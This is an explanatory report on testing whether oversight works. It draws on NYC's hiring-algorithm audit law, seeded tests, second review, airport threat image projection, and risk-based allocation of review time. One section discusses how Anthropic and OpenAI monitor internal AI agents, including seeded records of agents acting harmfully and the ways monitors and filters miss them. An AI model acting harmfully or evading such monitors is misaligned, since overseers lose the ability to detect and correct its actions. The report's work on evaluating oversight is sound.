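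Combining measures helps or hurts depending on whether a model has to exceed all of them or only one. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Covered if either test is positive | 4% | 19% |
| Covered only if both are positive | 36% | 1% |

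A rule that applies when a model meets either of two tests helps less if the tests share a weakness. Compute and pre-training loss, for example, can both miss a model whose strength comes from extra computation when it is used. If a rule applies only when both tests are met, a developer can avoid it by staying below one threshold, and will choose the cheaper one. California's and New York's heaviest duties work this way, with one threshold for compute and another for revenue. Replacing "and" with "or" there would make no sense, because supermarkets with more than $500 million in revenue would meet the test on revenue alone.

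It makes more sense for a rule to cover models that meet either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. EU law comes close to this, since the Commission can designate a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But the provider does not have to report a model below that threshold, so the Commission has to find out some other way that the model is worth examining.

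## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: three failures in one case

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers hiring software and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Nobody, including the city, knows how many employers it applies to. Employers can keep their tools outside the law (threshold avoidance), the published audits often reveal little about how a tool treats applicants (compliance theatre), and the city found almost nothing wrong with the audits it checked (rubber-stamp review).

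### What an employer must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion, if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a general statement on its careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but this law does not require the employer to offer one.

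The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

The auditor has to compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For a tool that picks people for the next round, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool picks. Then

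impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.436/0.517 = 0.84.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't include it or set any other minimum. The city's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other laws still ban discrimination. Another example in the rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144.

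For tools that give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. An employer with 2,000 applicants rarely interviews 1,000 of them, so the median measure can hide a difference near the top. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 540 people in the higher-scoring group and 460 in the other score above the median, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 200, about 117 come from the higher-scoring group and 83 from the other, which gives a ratio of 0.71 that the audit would not report.

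### The same software, with and without the law

The law applies only if an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two banks use the same program to score résumés. To decide whom to interview, the first gives the score 40% of the weight, a written test 35% and years of experience 25%. Because the score outweighs each of the other factors, the bank needs an audit and has to notify applicants. The second gives the score and the test 40% each and experience 20%. Its score doesn't outweigh the test, so it needs neither an audit nor a notice, even though the program scores applicants the same way at both banks.

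The first bank could escape the law by moving three points of weight from the score to the test, which would hardly change whom it interviews. The tool may also have more influence than its official weight suggests. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people who made the final choice themselves largely followed a strongly biased AI, so recruiters may do the same even when a bank says their own judgement counts for most.

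Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and, unlike a provider claiming an exemption under the EU's AI Act, does not have to register that decision. Some employers seem to misunderstand the test. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told Columbia News Service in 2024 that many use a loophole by claiming some human involvement (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). Human involvement alone does not exempt an employer whose recruiters give the score the most weight.

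### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much an ordinary applicant could find out. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study recorded 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because a missing document does not necessarily mean that an employer broke the law, so they do not conclude from the 5% rate that law-breaking is widespread. An employer without a posted audit might not use a hiring algorithm, or might have correctly decided that its tool falls outside the law. An employer without a visible notice might have emailed it to applicants, and the students could not see those emails because they did not apply.

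Other explanations involve a breach. The employer may never have heard of the law, or may be using the tool while still looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report where hardly anyone will find it, although the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place. Or it may have received a bad result and kept it private.

The 14 audits could therefore reflect very different rates of compliance. If a tenth of the 267 employers used a covered tool, about 27 needed an audit and roughly half complied. If half used one, about 134 needed an audit and only a tenth complied. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them, though some or all of the 23 may be right.

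Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Such withholding would explain why the published figures look so good, but the evidence is some auditors' recollections, and nobody has counted the withheld reports.

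An employer's lawyer could well recommend withholding a bad report. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the chance of paying it is 1%, the expected cost is $5,475. But a posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the maximum fine. Employers with the worst results, which applicants most need to see, therefore have the strongest reason not to post them.

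### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public collection and some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or positions.

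In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The other study's figure of nine in 386 counted individual ratios, not audits, and one audit can contain many ratios. An audit laid out like the city's first example has 23. If each had a 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A low ratio can also occur by chance when a group is small. The city's example includes 41 Native American applicants, and if the tool treated them exactly like white applicants, their ratio would still be below 0.8 about 7% of the time.

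Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x people are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

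Both limits assume that all the people whose group is unknown belong to the group being measured. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. The city's example leaves out 250 such people. For Black applicants, the limits are 170/640, or 26.6%, and 420/640, or 65.6%. With the white rate held at 51.7%, the reported ratio of 0.84 could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27.

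By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high for a reader to take a reported 0.84 as a pass.

Some audits may have had no connection with real applicants. The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores treat all groups alike on average, whatever the tool does, so an audit based on them can find bias only by accident. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

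Most reports used data from real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. If one employer in the pool interviews the top half of its applicants and another interviews the top 5%, the pooled ratio may not match either employer's own ratio.

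The audits also contained mistakes and omissions. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. The rules require the date the employer began using the tool, but it was missing from 86%. One auditor marked its audits as having "passed" various standards even where the background of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it recorded a fail.

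### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert on AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill this gap when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach".

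The State Comptroller's office examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

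The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had broken the law, though it could have done both. This comes close to rubber-stamp review. However, the 17 violations the Comptroller identified are only potential ones, and the department declined to investigate them all fully, so nobody has established how many were real.

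The review also could not find an employer that had ignored the law altogether, because the department took the 32 companies from lists of those with published audits. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made the lists, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits.

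The department relied on complaints to find other violations. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

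In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, more help from the technology office and demonstrations of the tools. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

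By 2026, the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, from October. He could reverse the department's refusal to look for violations without a complaint. His early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring tools.

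### Auditors and data that did not exist before

Wright and colleagues criticise the law heavily but credit it with making employers measure their tools, discuss what the tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told Columbia News Service that he had heard of employers giving up AI they had used.

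Using fewer AI tools does not necessarily reduce discrimination. Schulman said some of his clients had hoped AI would help them notice candidates they would otherwise overlook. Without it, they might go back to alumni networks and word of mouth. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so neither applicants nor researchers can compare the recruiters with the tools.

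It is easier to show that the law has produced useful evidence. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations and published a dataset that anyone can check for mistakes. The Comptroller's auditors could find 17 potential violations only because the companies had posted their audits. The audits were not all favourable, since many employers published ratios below 0.8. But this evidence comes from employers that chose to publish, and it can't show whether discrimination in the city has risen or fallen.

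### Where the chain could have broken

Employers that decide their tool falls outside the law don't notify applicants, so an applicant may never learn that software scored her. The city asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which she can't do if she doesn't know about the tool. Without complaints, the department has no leads and fines hardly anyone. Employers with bad audit results then have little to fear from keeping them private, so the audits the department reviews are mostly those that employers were willing to make public.

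A public register would help with the later part of this chain. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit each audit to the city before using the tool, and that the city keep old versions online. Employers could no longer replace a bad report unnoticed, and applicants would know where to look. But a register of audits alone would not solve null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would have no entry. The city would also have to make employers register their exemptions. An applicant who learned that a company used a scoring tool, but found neither an audit nor an exemption in the register, would then have good grounds for a complaint.

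Duties on vendors would take effect earlier. The city's guidance makes employers alone responsible for the audit, although most of them rent the software from a vendor that holds the training data and knows who its customers are. If vendors had to get every scoring tool audited, neither bank in the example could avoid an audit by changing its weights. Wright and colleagues note that the city has no power over developers based elsewhere. The city could get round this by allowing employers to use only tools whose vendors had registered an audit. Employers would still have to supply some figures themselves, because a vendor's audit would not show what happens at each employer's own cut-off.

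The third option is to inspect employers that have posted nothing. If the city drew 100 of them at random and found that 20 were using a covered tool without an audit, the true share among all such employers would probably be between 13% and 29%. This would be the first estimate of non-compliance, which outside researchers cannot produce. Sources disagree on whether the city needs a new power to do this. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Both views may be partly right if the department has general powers that Local Law 144 does not provide.

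Inspection would expose employers that are hiding a bad audit, but it wouldn't affect the bank that lawfully moved three points of weight. The city would have to change the law's definition of a covered tool to reach that bank. Wright and colleagues consider this the most important reform, and want the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The other changes would work better after this one, because a missing audit from an employer known to use such a tool would then break the law.

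Other states have not copied the New York model closely. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants a tool's trade name, its purpose and the data it analyses, but will not require a bias audit, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Applicants there will have the details they need to complain, as long as the employer accepts that the tool is a "substantial factor" in its decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, so an employer there can't satisfy the law just by publishing a bad impact ratio.

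## How to test whether a review works

New York City's consumer department completed all 32 of its reviews of bias audits, but that count doesn't show whether the reviews caught the problems they should have. The State Comptroller's staff had to repeat them to learn how much the department might have missed.

Approval logs have the same weakness. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, users refused less than half as often in August as in March. They may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

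Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases, 30 of them bad, and each approves 97%. One reads the files, and the other stops cases more or less at random.

| | Careful: stopped | Careful: approved | Inattentive: stopped | Inattentive: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases (30) | 27 | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| Acceptable cases (970) | 3 | 967 | 29 | 941 |
| All cases (1,000) | 30 | 970 | 30 | 970 |

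The log contains only the bottom row, which is identical for both reviewers. The top row gives the catch rate, which is 27/30 (90%) for the careful reviewer and 1/30 (3%) for the other. The middle row gives the false-alarm rate, which is 0.3% for the careful reviewer and 3% for the other. To fill in the top two rows, somebody has to know the right answer for at least some cases.

### Planting cases with known answers

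In a seeded test, the tester prepares the cases herself, so she knows the correct decision for each one. At the invented welfare agency, a senior caseworker could copy some closed applications, change the names, and add mistakes that the model has made before, such as counting a single insurance payment as monthly income. She would then put the files into the ordinary queue with the recommendation "refuse" and record how many of these recommendations her colleagues overturn.

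Suppose they catch all 60 of 60 seeded cases. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, because a reviewer who misses a few bad cases in a hundred might get through 60 without a miss. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n cases is

(1 − m)^n

If the true miss rate (m) is 5%, the chance of no misses in 60 cases (n) is 4.6%. If the review catches all 60, the agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. As a shortcut, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n cases without a miss, so the agency would need about 300 such cases to bring the limit down to 1%.

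A more likely result is that the caseworkers miss some. If they miss 9 of 60, the measured miss rate p is 15%. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small numbers of misses, and with none it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval is safer:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from 8% to 26%. If the seeded cases are about as hard as real ones, caseworkers miss between 0.6 and 2.1 of the day's eight wrong recommendations. This estimate is precise enough to tell a working review from a rubber stamp, but not to rank colleagues, since one who misses 9 of 60 and another who misses 4 could easily be equally good.

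The result covers only the kinds of mistake the tester thought of. If every seeded file contains a wrong number visible in an attachment, the agency won't learn how often its caseworkers notice that the model has left out a disability allowance. Seeding also changes what it measures. Four seeded cases a day would raise the share of bad cases from 2% to 3%, and people who see bad cases more often tend to stop a larger share of them, as happened in the experiments with cancer cells. The agency should also seed some acceptable cases with odd paperwork, or a caseworker could get a perfect score by changing every refusal.

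### Reviewing approvals a second time

In a blind second review, a second caseworker decides a real case from the beginning. She sees the application and its attachments, but not the model's recommendation or the first caseworker's verdict, because knowing that a colleague had approved the case would probably make her lean towards agreeing.

Suppose the agency handles 8,000 recommendations in a month and its caseworkers change 50 of them. Second reviewers go through all 50 and agree with 36 of the changes. They also take 250 of the 7,950 approvals at random and find four that were wrong, or 1.6%. Across all the approvals that would be about 127 errors, so the estimated catch rate is

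36 / (36 + 127) = 22%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only four errors. The 95% interval for the share of wrong approvals runs from 0.6% to 4.0%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 10% to 42%. Reviewing the 250 files a second time takes 50 hours alone, at 12 minutes per file. Seeded tests give a more precise estimate for the same work, because every seeded case is bad, while nearly all the randomly chosen approvals are fine. But second reviewers can find mistakes that nobody expected.

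The caseworkers can also be wrong. If both learned the job from the same faulty manual, they will agree on the wrong answer and the review will look better than it is. The agency could have somebody outside the office check the disagreements and a few of the agreements.

### What timing and override rates can rule out

Two cheaper checks use data that most agencies already have. They can sometimes prove that a review doesn't work, but not that it does.

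The agency could time experienced colleagues who read whole applications and decide them correctly. If even the fastest need four minutes, a caseworker who approves a case after two seconds has not examined it. This kind of test needs no seeded cases, and Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per claim fails it. The agency should look at individual times, because its average of 2.7 minutes per case could come from 90 full checks and 310 glances.

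A long review time proves much less than a short one, since a caseworker can leave a file open while she eats lunch, and may well do so once she learns that her manager looks at the times. Whether she opened the bank statement is somewhat better evidence. Some short reviews are legitimate, because if the first page shows that an applicant lives in another country, the caseworker may not need to read the other nine.

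The override rate becomes more useful when the agency knows how often the model is wrong. With an error rate e, a catch rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

If the agency knows only the override rate and the model's error rate, it can't work out what share of the model's errors caseworkers catch, or how often they override correct recommendations. But it can calculate the largest share they could be catching by assuming every override was right and dividing the override rate by the error rate. In the example, caseworkers override 50 of 8,000 recommendations, or 0.625%, and the model is wrong 2% of the time, so they catch at most about 31% of its errors.

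A high override rate doesn't show that a review works. Caseworkers who override 2% of recommendations might be correcting every error, or they might be changing 160 good decisions a month and leaving all the bad ones unchanged. Calculating the limit also requires a current, local error rate. If the agency uses the provider's figure of 1% when the model is wrong 2% of the time, it will calculate a limit of 62% instead of 31%.

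### Following a refusal to the end

A reviewer can catch a mistake without changing the outcome for the applicant. To check for this, an investigator could trace the month's 50 overrides from the caseworker's screen to the letters sent to applicants. She might find that a supervisor restored the model's recommendation in 30 cases and that a nightly software update overwrote another five. Only 15 applicants would then have received a different letter, so the effective catch rate would be far below 22%, even if the caseworkers read carefully.

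Counting the refusals that changed an outcome tests the reviewers' authority, which none of the other checks measures. If nobody can find one in a year, the review is probably a formality, unless the model made no mistakes. But a low count can be misleading where staff settle problems early. A caseworker who phones the provider and gets a fault corrected has prevented many bad recommendations without refusing any. A refusal may also have made the outcome worse, so the investigator still has to check whether the reviewer or the model was right.

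### Fictional bombs in airport luggage

Airport security has more experience with seeded tests than any office that reviews AI. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Britain regulates its use for cabin baggage, and the company QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the British scheme for over 20 years. The idea is older than its use in airports. According to Schwaninger and Wales, Broadbent noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators.

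The best evidence on how well these tests work comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed four years of data from a European airport. The data covered about 1.2 million seeded tests of 728 security officers, with fictional items in 2.9% of bags. When an officer presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it, so a test never replaces the inspection of a real bag.

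Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good officers from weaker ones. They used a measure called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. Experts recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory training. Reliability r rises with the number of tests by the Spearman–Brown formula. With k times as many tests, it becomes

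k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

so if 100 tests give 0.7, then 200 give 0.82. In the first half-year, officers needed 93 tests each to reach 0.7 and 159 to reach 0.8. By the last, they needed 189 and 324, and more than four-fifths of them had not had 324.

The numbers rose because the officers' scores rose. When nearly all officers catch more than 90% of the fictional items, their scores differ little. The officers may have become more skilled or may have learned to recognize the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, so an officer could see some of the same ones for years. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

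Airports can compare these scores with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Officers caught 79% of the items in nearly 1,200 such tests. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional items had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real ones, which would take an average officer from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate link in one set of data and none in another. However, officers scored higher on the fictional items than on the real ones, so an airport should not expect an officer with a score of 90% to stop 90% of real bombs.

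Part of the reason is that some images look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, officers considered about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could make the tests less effective. The immediate feedback may also mislead officers who only ever see fictional threats. They may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once they learn that the system inserted nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep the covert tests.

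The airport's data also have no false-alarm rate. The system recorded only how many ordinary bags officers rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. So nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from officers getting better at spotting threats and how much from their being more willing to reject bags. Airports could measure the false-alarm rate by inserting stored images of whole bags, some with a threat and some without.

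Another advantage of whole-bag images is that airports can inspect them beforehand and remove any that look fake or are too easy. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, studied a system for checked luggage that inserted stored images of whole bags containing a threat. Scores from this system were reliable, unlike those for cabin luggage, where the software inserted only the threat, but that may be because the cabin tests were too easy.

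Agencies can use seeded tests to improve working conditions as well as to grade people. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of seeded-test data in which officers' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the European airport, officers usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation for people who supervise AI agents. An agency could use its own seeded cases to find out how long its caseworkers should review without a break.

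### What Anthropic counts when it oversees its own agents

AI companies face the same problem with the agents they use internally. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its AI development, including its oversight of internal agents (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company wrote that developers should minimise the gap between what they know and what the public knows.

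Anthropic's oversight figures cover how much of its agents' activity passes through a monitor, how quickly reviews happen and how often cases are escalated. In August 2026, 100% of the activity was monitored, 0.002% of actions were blocked and humans carried out about 50 reviews a week, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone.

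Full coverage matters because a monitor can't catch an action it never receives, but none of these figures is a catch rate. The 0.002% is like an override rate, so interpreting it requires knowing how many actions were harmful. The monitors could have blocked every harmful action if one action in 100,000 was harmful, but at most 2% of them if one in 1,000 was. PyTorchKR says that outsiders would need a published detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts by third parties to get past the monitors in order to verify the figures.

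GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which predates the September figures, describes seeded tests of this kind at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies write records of agents doing something harmful and check whether their monitors, which review what agents have already done, flag the records. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these records but not how often the records reached a person, and later filters can discard flagged cases. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged on their own, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

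GovAI wants companies to report how many seeded records reach human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. If monitors flag 90% of the harmful records, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive, the whole process catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, but a company that published only the monitors' result would report 90%.

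Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so they could test the human reviewers directly. If the evaluators added five seeded cases a week to the 50 that people already review, they would have 60 seeded cases after 12 weeks.

### Attention, trust and safety

Seeded tests take time away from real cases. Four seeded cases a day would take up to 48 of the 1,080 minutes the welfare agency's three caseworkers have, and they already can't read most of the files. The agency could run the test for 15 working days to collect its 60 cases, then stop until the next quarter. If the caseworkers catch only a fifth of them, the test will have been worth the 12 hours, because it will have shown the agency that most of its review time isn't protecting anyone.

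Some reviewers will feel that their employer is using seeded cases to trap them. The cases involve only ordinary work and no temptation to do wrong, but the feeling is reasonable if managers keep the tests secret or discipline someone for a single miss. The officers at the European airport knew about the tests. An agency could likewise announce its tests, show reviewers their misses soon afterwards, and use the results first to judge workloads and screens. The airport data are a good argument against penalties based on a few cases, because even 100 tests per person were barely enough for a first indication. A manager whose performance is judged by the catch rate shouldn't choose the seeded cases, because they will tend to get easier.

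The danger to other people is harder to deal with. If a seeded application gets through, the agency could pay money to somebody who doesn't exist. In a hospital, a false scan could end up in a real patient's record, or occupy a radiologist while an urgent patient waits. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the dangerous command didn't run when a tester approved it, and other seeded tests need the same protection. The agency should use invented people, never altered copies of a live file, and give each case a mark that the payment system can read but the caseworker can't see. The software should block any letter or payment for a marked case, and remove the case once the caseworker has decided. Someone on duty needs the full list of seeded cases in case a test goes wrong, and the agency has to keep those cases out of its statistics and out of the data it uses to train the next model.

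A hospital should keep seeded cases out of the live queue where even a short delay could hurt someone, as in an emergency department. It can instead test doctors on old scans in a separate session, although doctors who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual. It can also use blind second review of finished cases, which puts no false information in front of anyone. When second reviewers find a real mistake, the hospital has to call that patient back, so it needs to set aside staff for this before it draws the sample.

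## Matching the amount of review to the risk

An agency that has tested its reviewers knows roughly what share of bad cases they catch in the time they have. It can often prevent more harm with the same staff by shifting their time from decisions where a mistake would be minor to decisions where it would be serious. Policymakers call this proportionate or risk-based oversight.

For a group of n similar decisions,

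expected harm prevented = n × p × L × H(t)

Here p is the probability that the machine's recommendation is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong recommendation goes through, and H(t) is the catch rate when a reviewer spends t minutes on each case. The agency adds up the results for all its groups and looks for the division of its reviewers' available time that makes the total largest.

The catch rate rises with time, but more and more slowly, because reviewers find the obvious errors first. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of teams that check AI output, use an exponential curve for this. Written as a catch rate, it is

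H(t) = m × (1 − e^(−kt))

where m is the largest share of errors that any amount of review could catch, and k measures how quickly a reviewer finds them.

### A day with 1,000 decisions

Suppose the welfare agency's three caseworkers now face 1,000 decisions a day, with a combined 1,080 minutes to review them. Most concern small sums, but a few determine whether a family keeps its disability support for years. Assume m is 0.9 and k is 0.1 per minute, so a 12-minute review catches 63% of errors.

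The agency could give every case 1.08 minutes. Or it could give each high-risk case 30 minutes and each medium-risk case 8, and use the remaining hour for full 12-minute reviews of five low-risk cases picked at random.

| Risk | Decisions | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected daily loss | Prevented with equal time | Prevented with time matched to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 0.5% | $100 | $450 | $41 | $2 |
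| Medium | 90 | 2% | $2,000 | $3,600 | $332 | $1,784 |
| High | 10 | 5% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $2,303 | $21,380 |

Giving every case the same review time prevents about $2,700 of losses a day, while matching the time to the risk prevents about $23,200. On these assumptions, the best possible split is 48 minutes for each high-risk case, just under seven minutes for each medium-risk case and none for the rest. It would prevent only 3% more, so the agency doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

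The hour spent on low-risk cases prevents less than $2 of losses, when it would prevent about $500 if spent on the high-risk cases. The agency reviews the low-risk cases anyway to find out whether they really are low-risk.

The size of the advantage depends on the curve. If errors were visible almost at a glance, with k at 1 per minute, equal time would already catch 59% of them, and matching time to risk would prevent only about 50% more. The value of m doesn't affect the comparison between the two plans, but it greatly affects how much each one prevents. If caseworkers defer to the model so much that they never catch more than 30% of its errors, even the better plan prevents only about $7,700 a day. An agency therefore needs seeded tests at several review lengths before it can trust a calculation like this.

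### Decisions that are not worth reviewing

Bartolucci and Vivo also derive the error probability below which checking a case is a poor use of time. Allowing for errors that no review would catch, it is

v / (k × m × L)

where v is the harm that one more minute of review would prevent elsewhere. At the best split in the example, v is about $1.85. A $100 decision then deserves a review only if it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, while for a $50,000 decision 0.04% is enough. Above the threshold, each doubling of the error probability or the loss adds about seven minutes.

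The threshold rises when reviewers are busy, because each minute has more competing uses. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common. Similarly, if 30 high-risk cases arrived at the agency one day instead of 10, the best split would give them 36 minutes each and the medium-risk cases nothing. Even with this split, 90 decisions with $3,600 in expected losses would go out unread. The agency needs a plan for days like this, such as postponing some decisions or borrowing staff.

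Review can also do harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple condition for when reviewing a case is better than accepting the machine's answer:

p > r + c / L

Here r is the probability that the case is still wrong after the review, and c is what the review costs. If a model gets 0.5% of low-risk cases wrong, and caseworkers who hurry through them change enough correct recommendations to leave 1% wrong, the review would be worse than no review even if their time were free.

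*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on whether a person can do anything about the error, not only on the expected loss. A caseworker who spends half an hour reviewing a $50,000 payment may prevent nothing if the money left the bank yesterday. On the paper's benchmark, ranking cases by risk alone did nearly as well on one measure as ranking them by both factors, but did worse on another. These results depend on assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

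### How governments and banks set tiers

Most official schemes use a questionnaire or a definition to sort whole systems into tiers, without estimating p, L or a catch rate. This is cruder than the approach in the example, because a single benefits system may make all 1,000 of the day's decisions, and it gets one tier covering both the late fee and the disability support.

Canada has the most detailed public scheme. Federal departments fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment now has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk answers are worth at most 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

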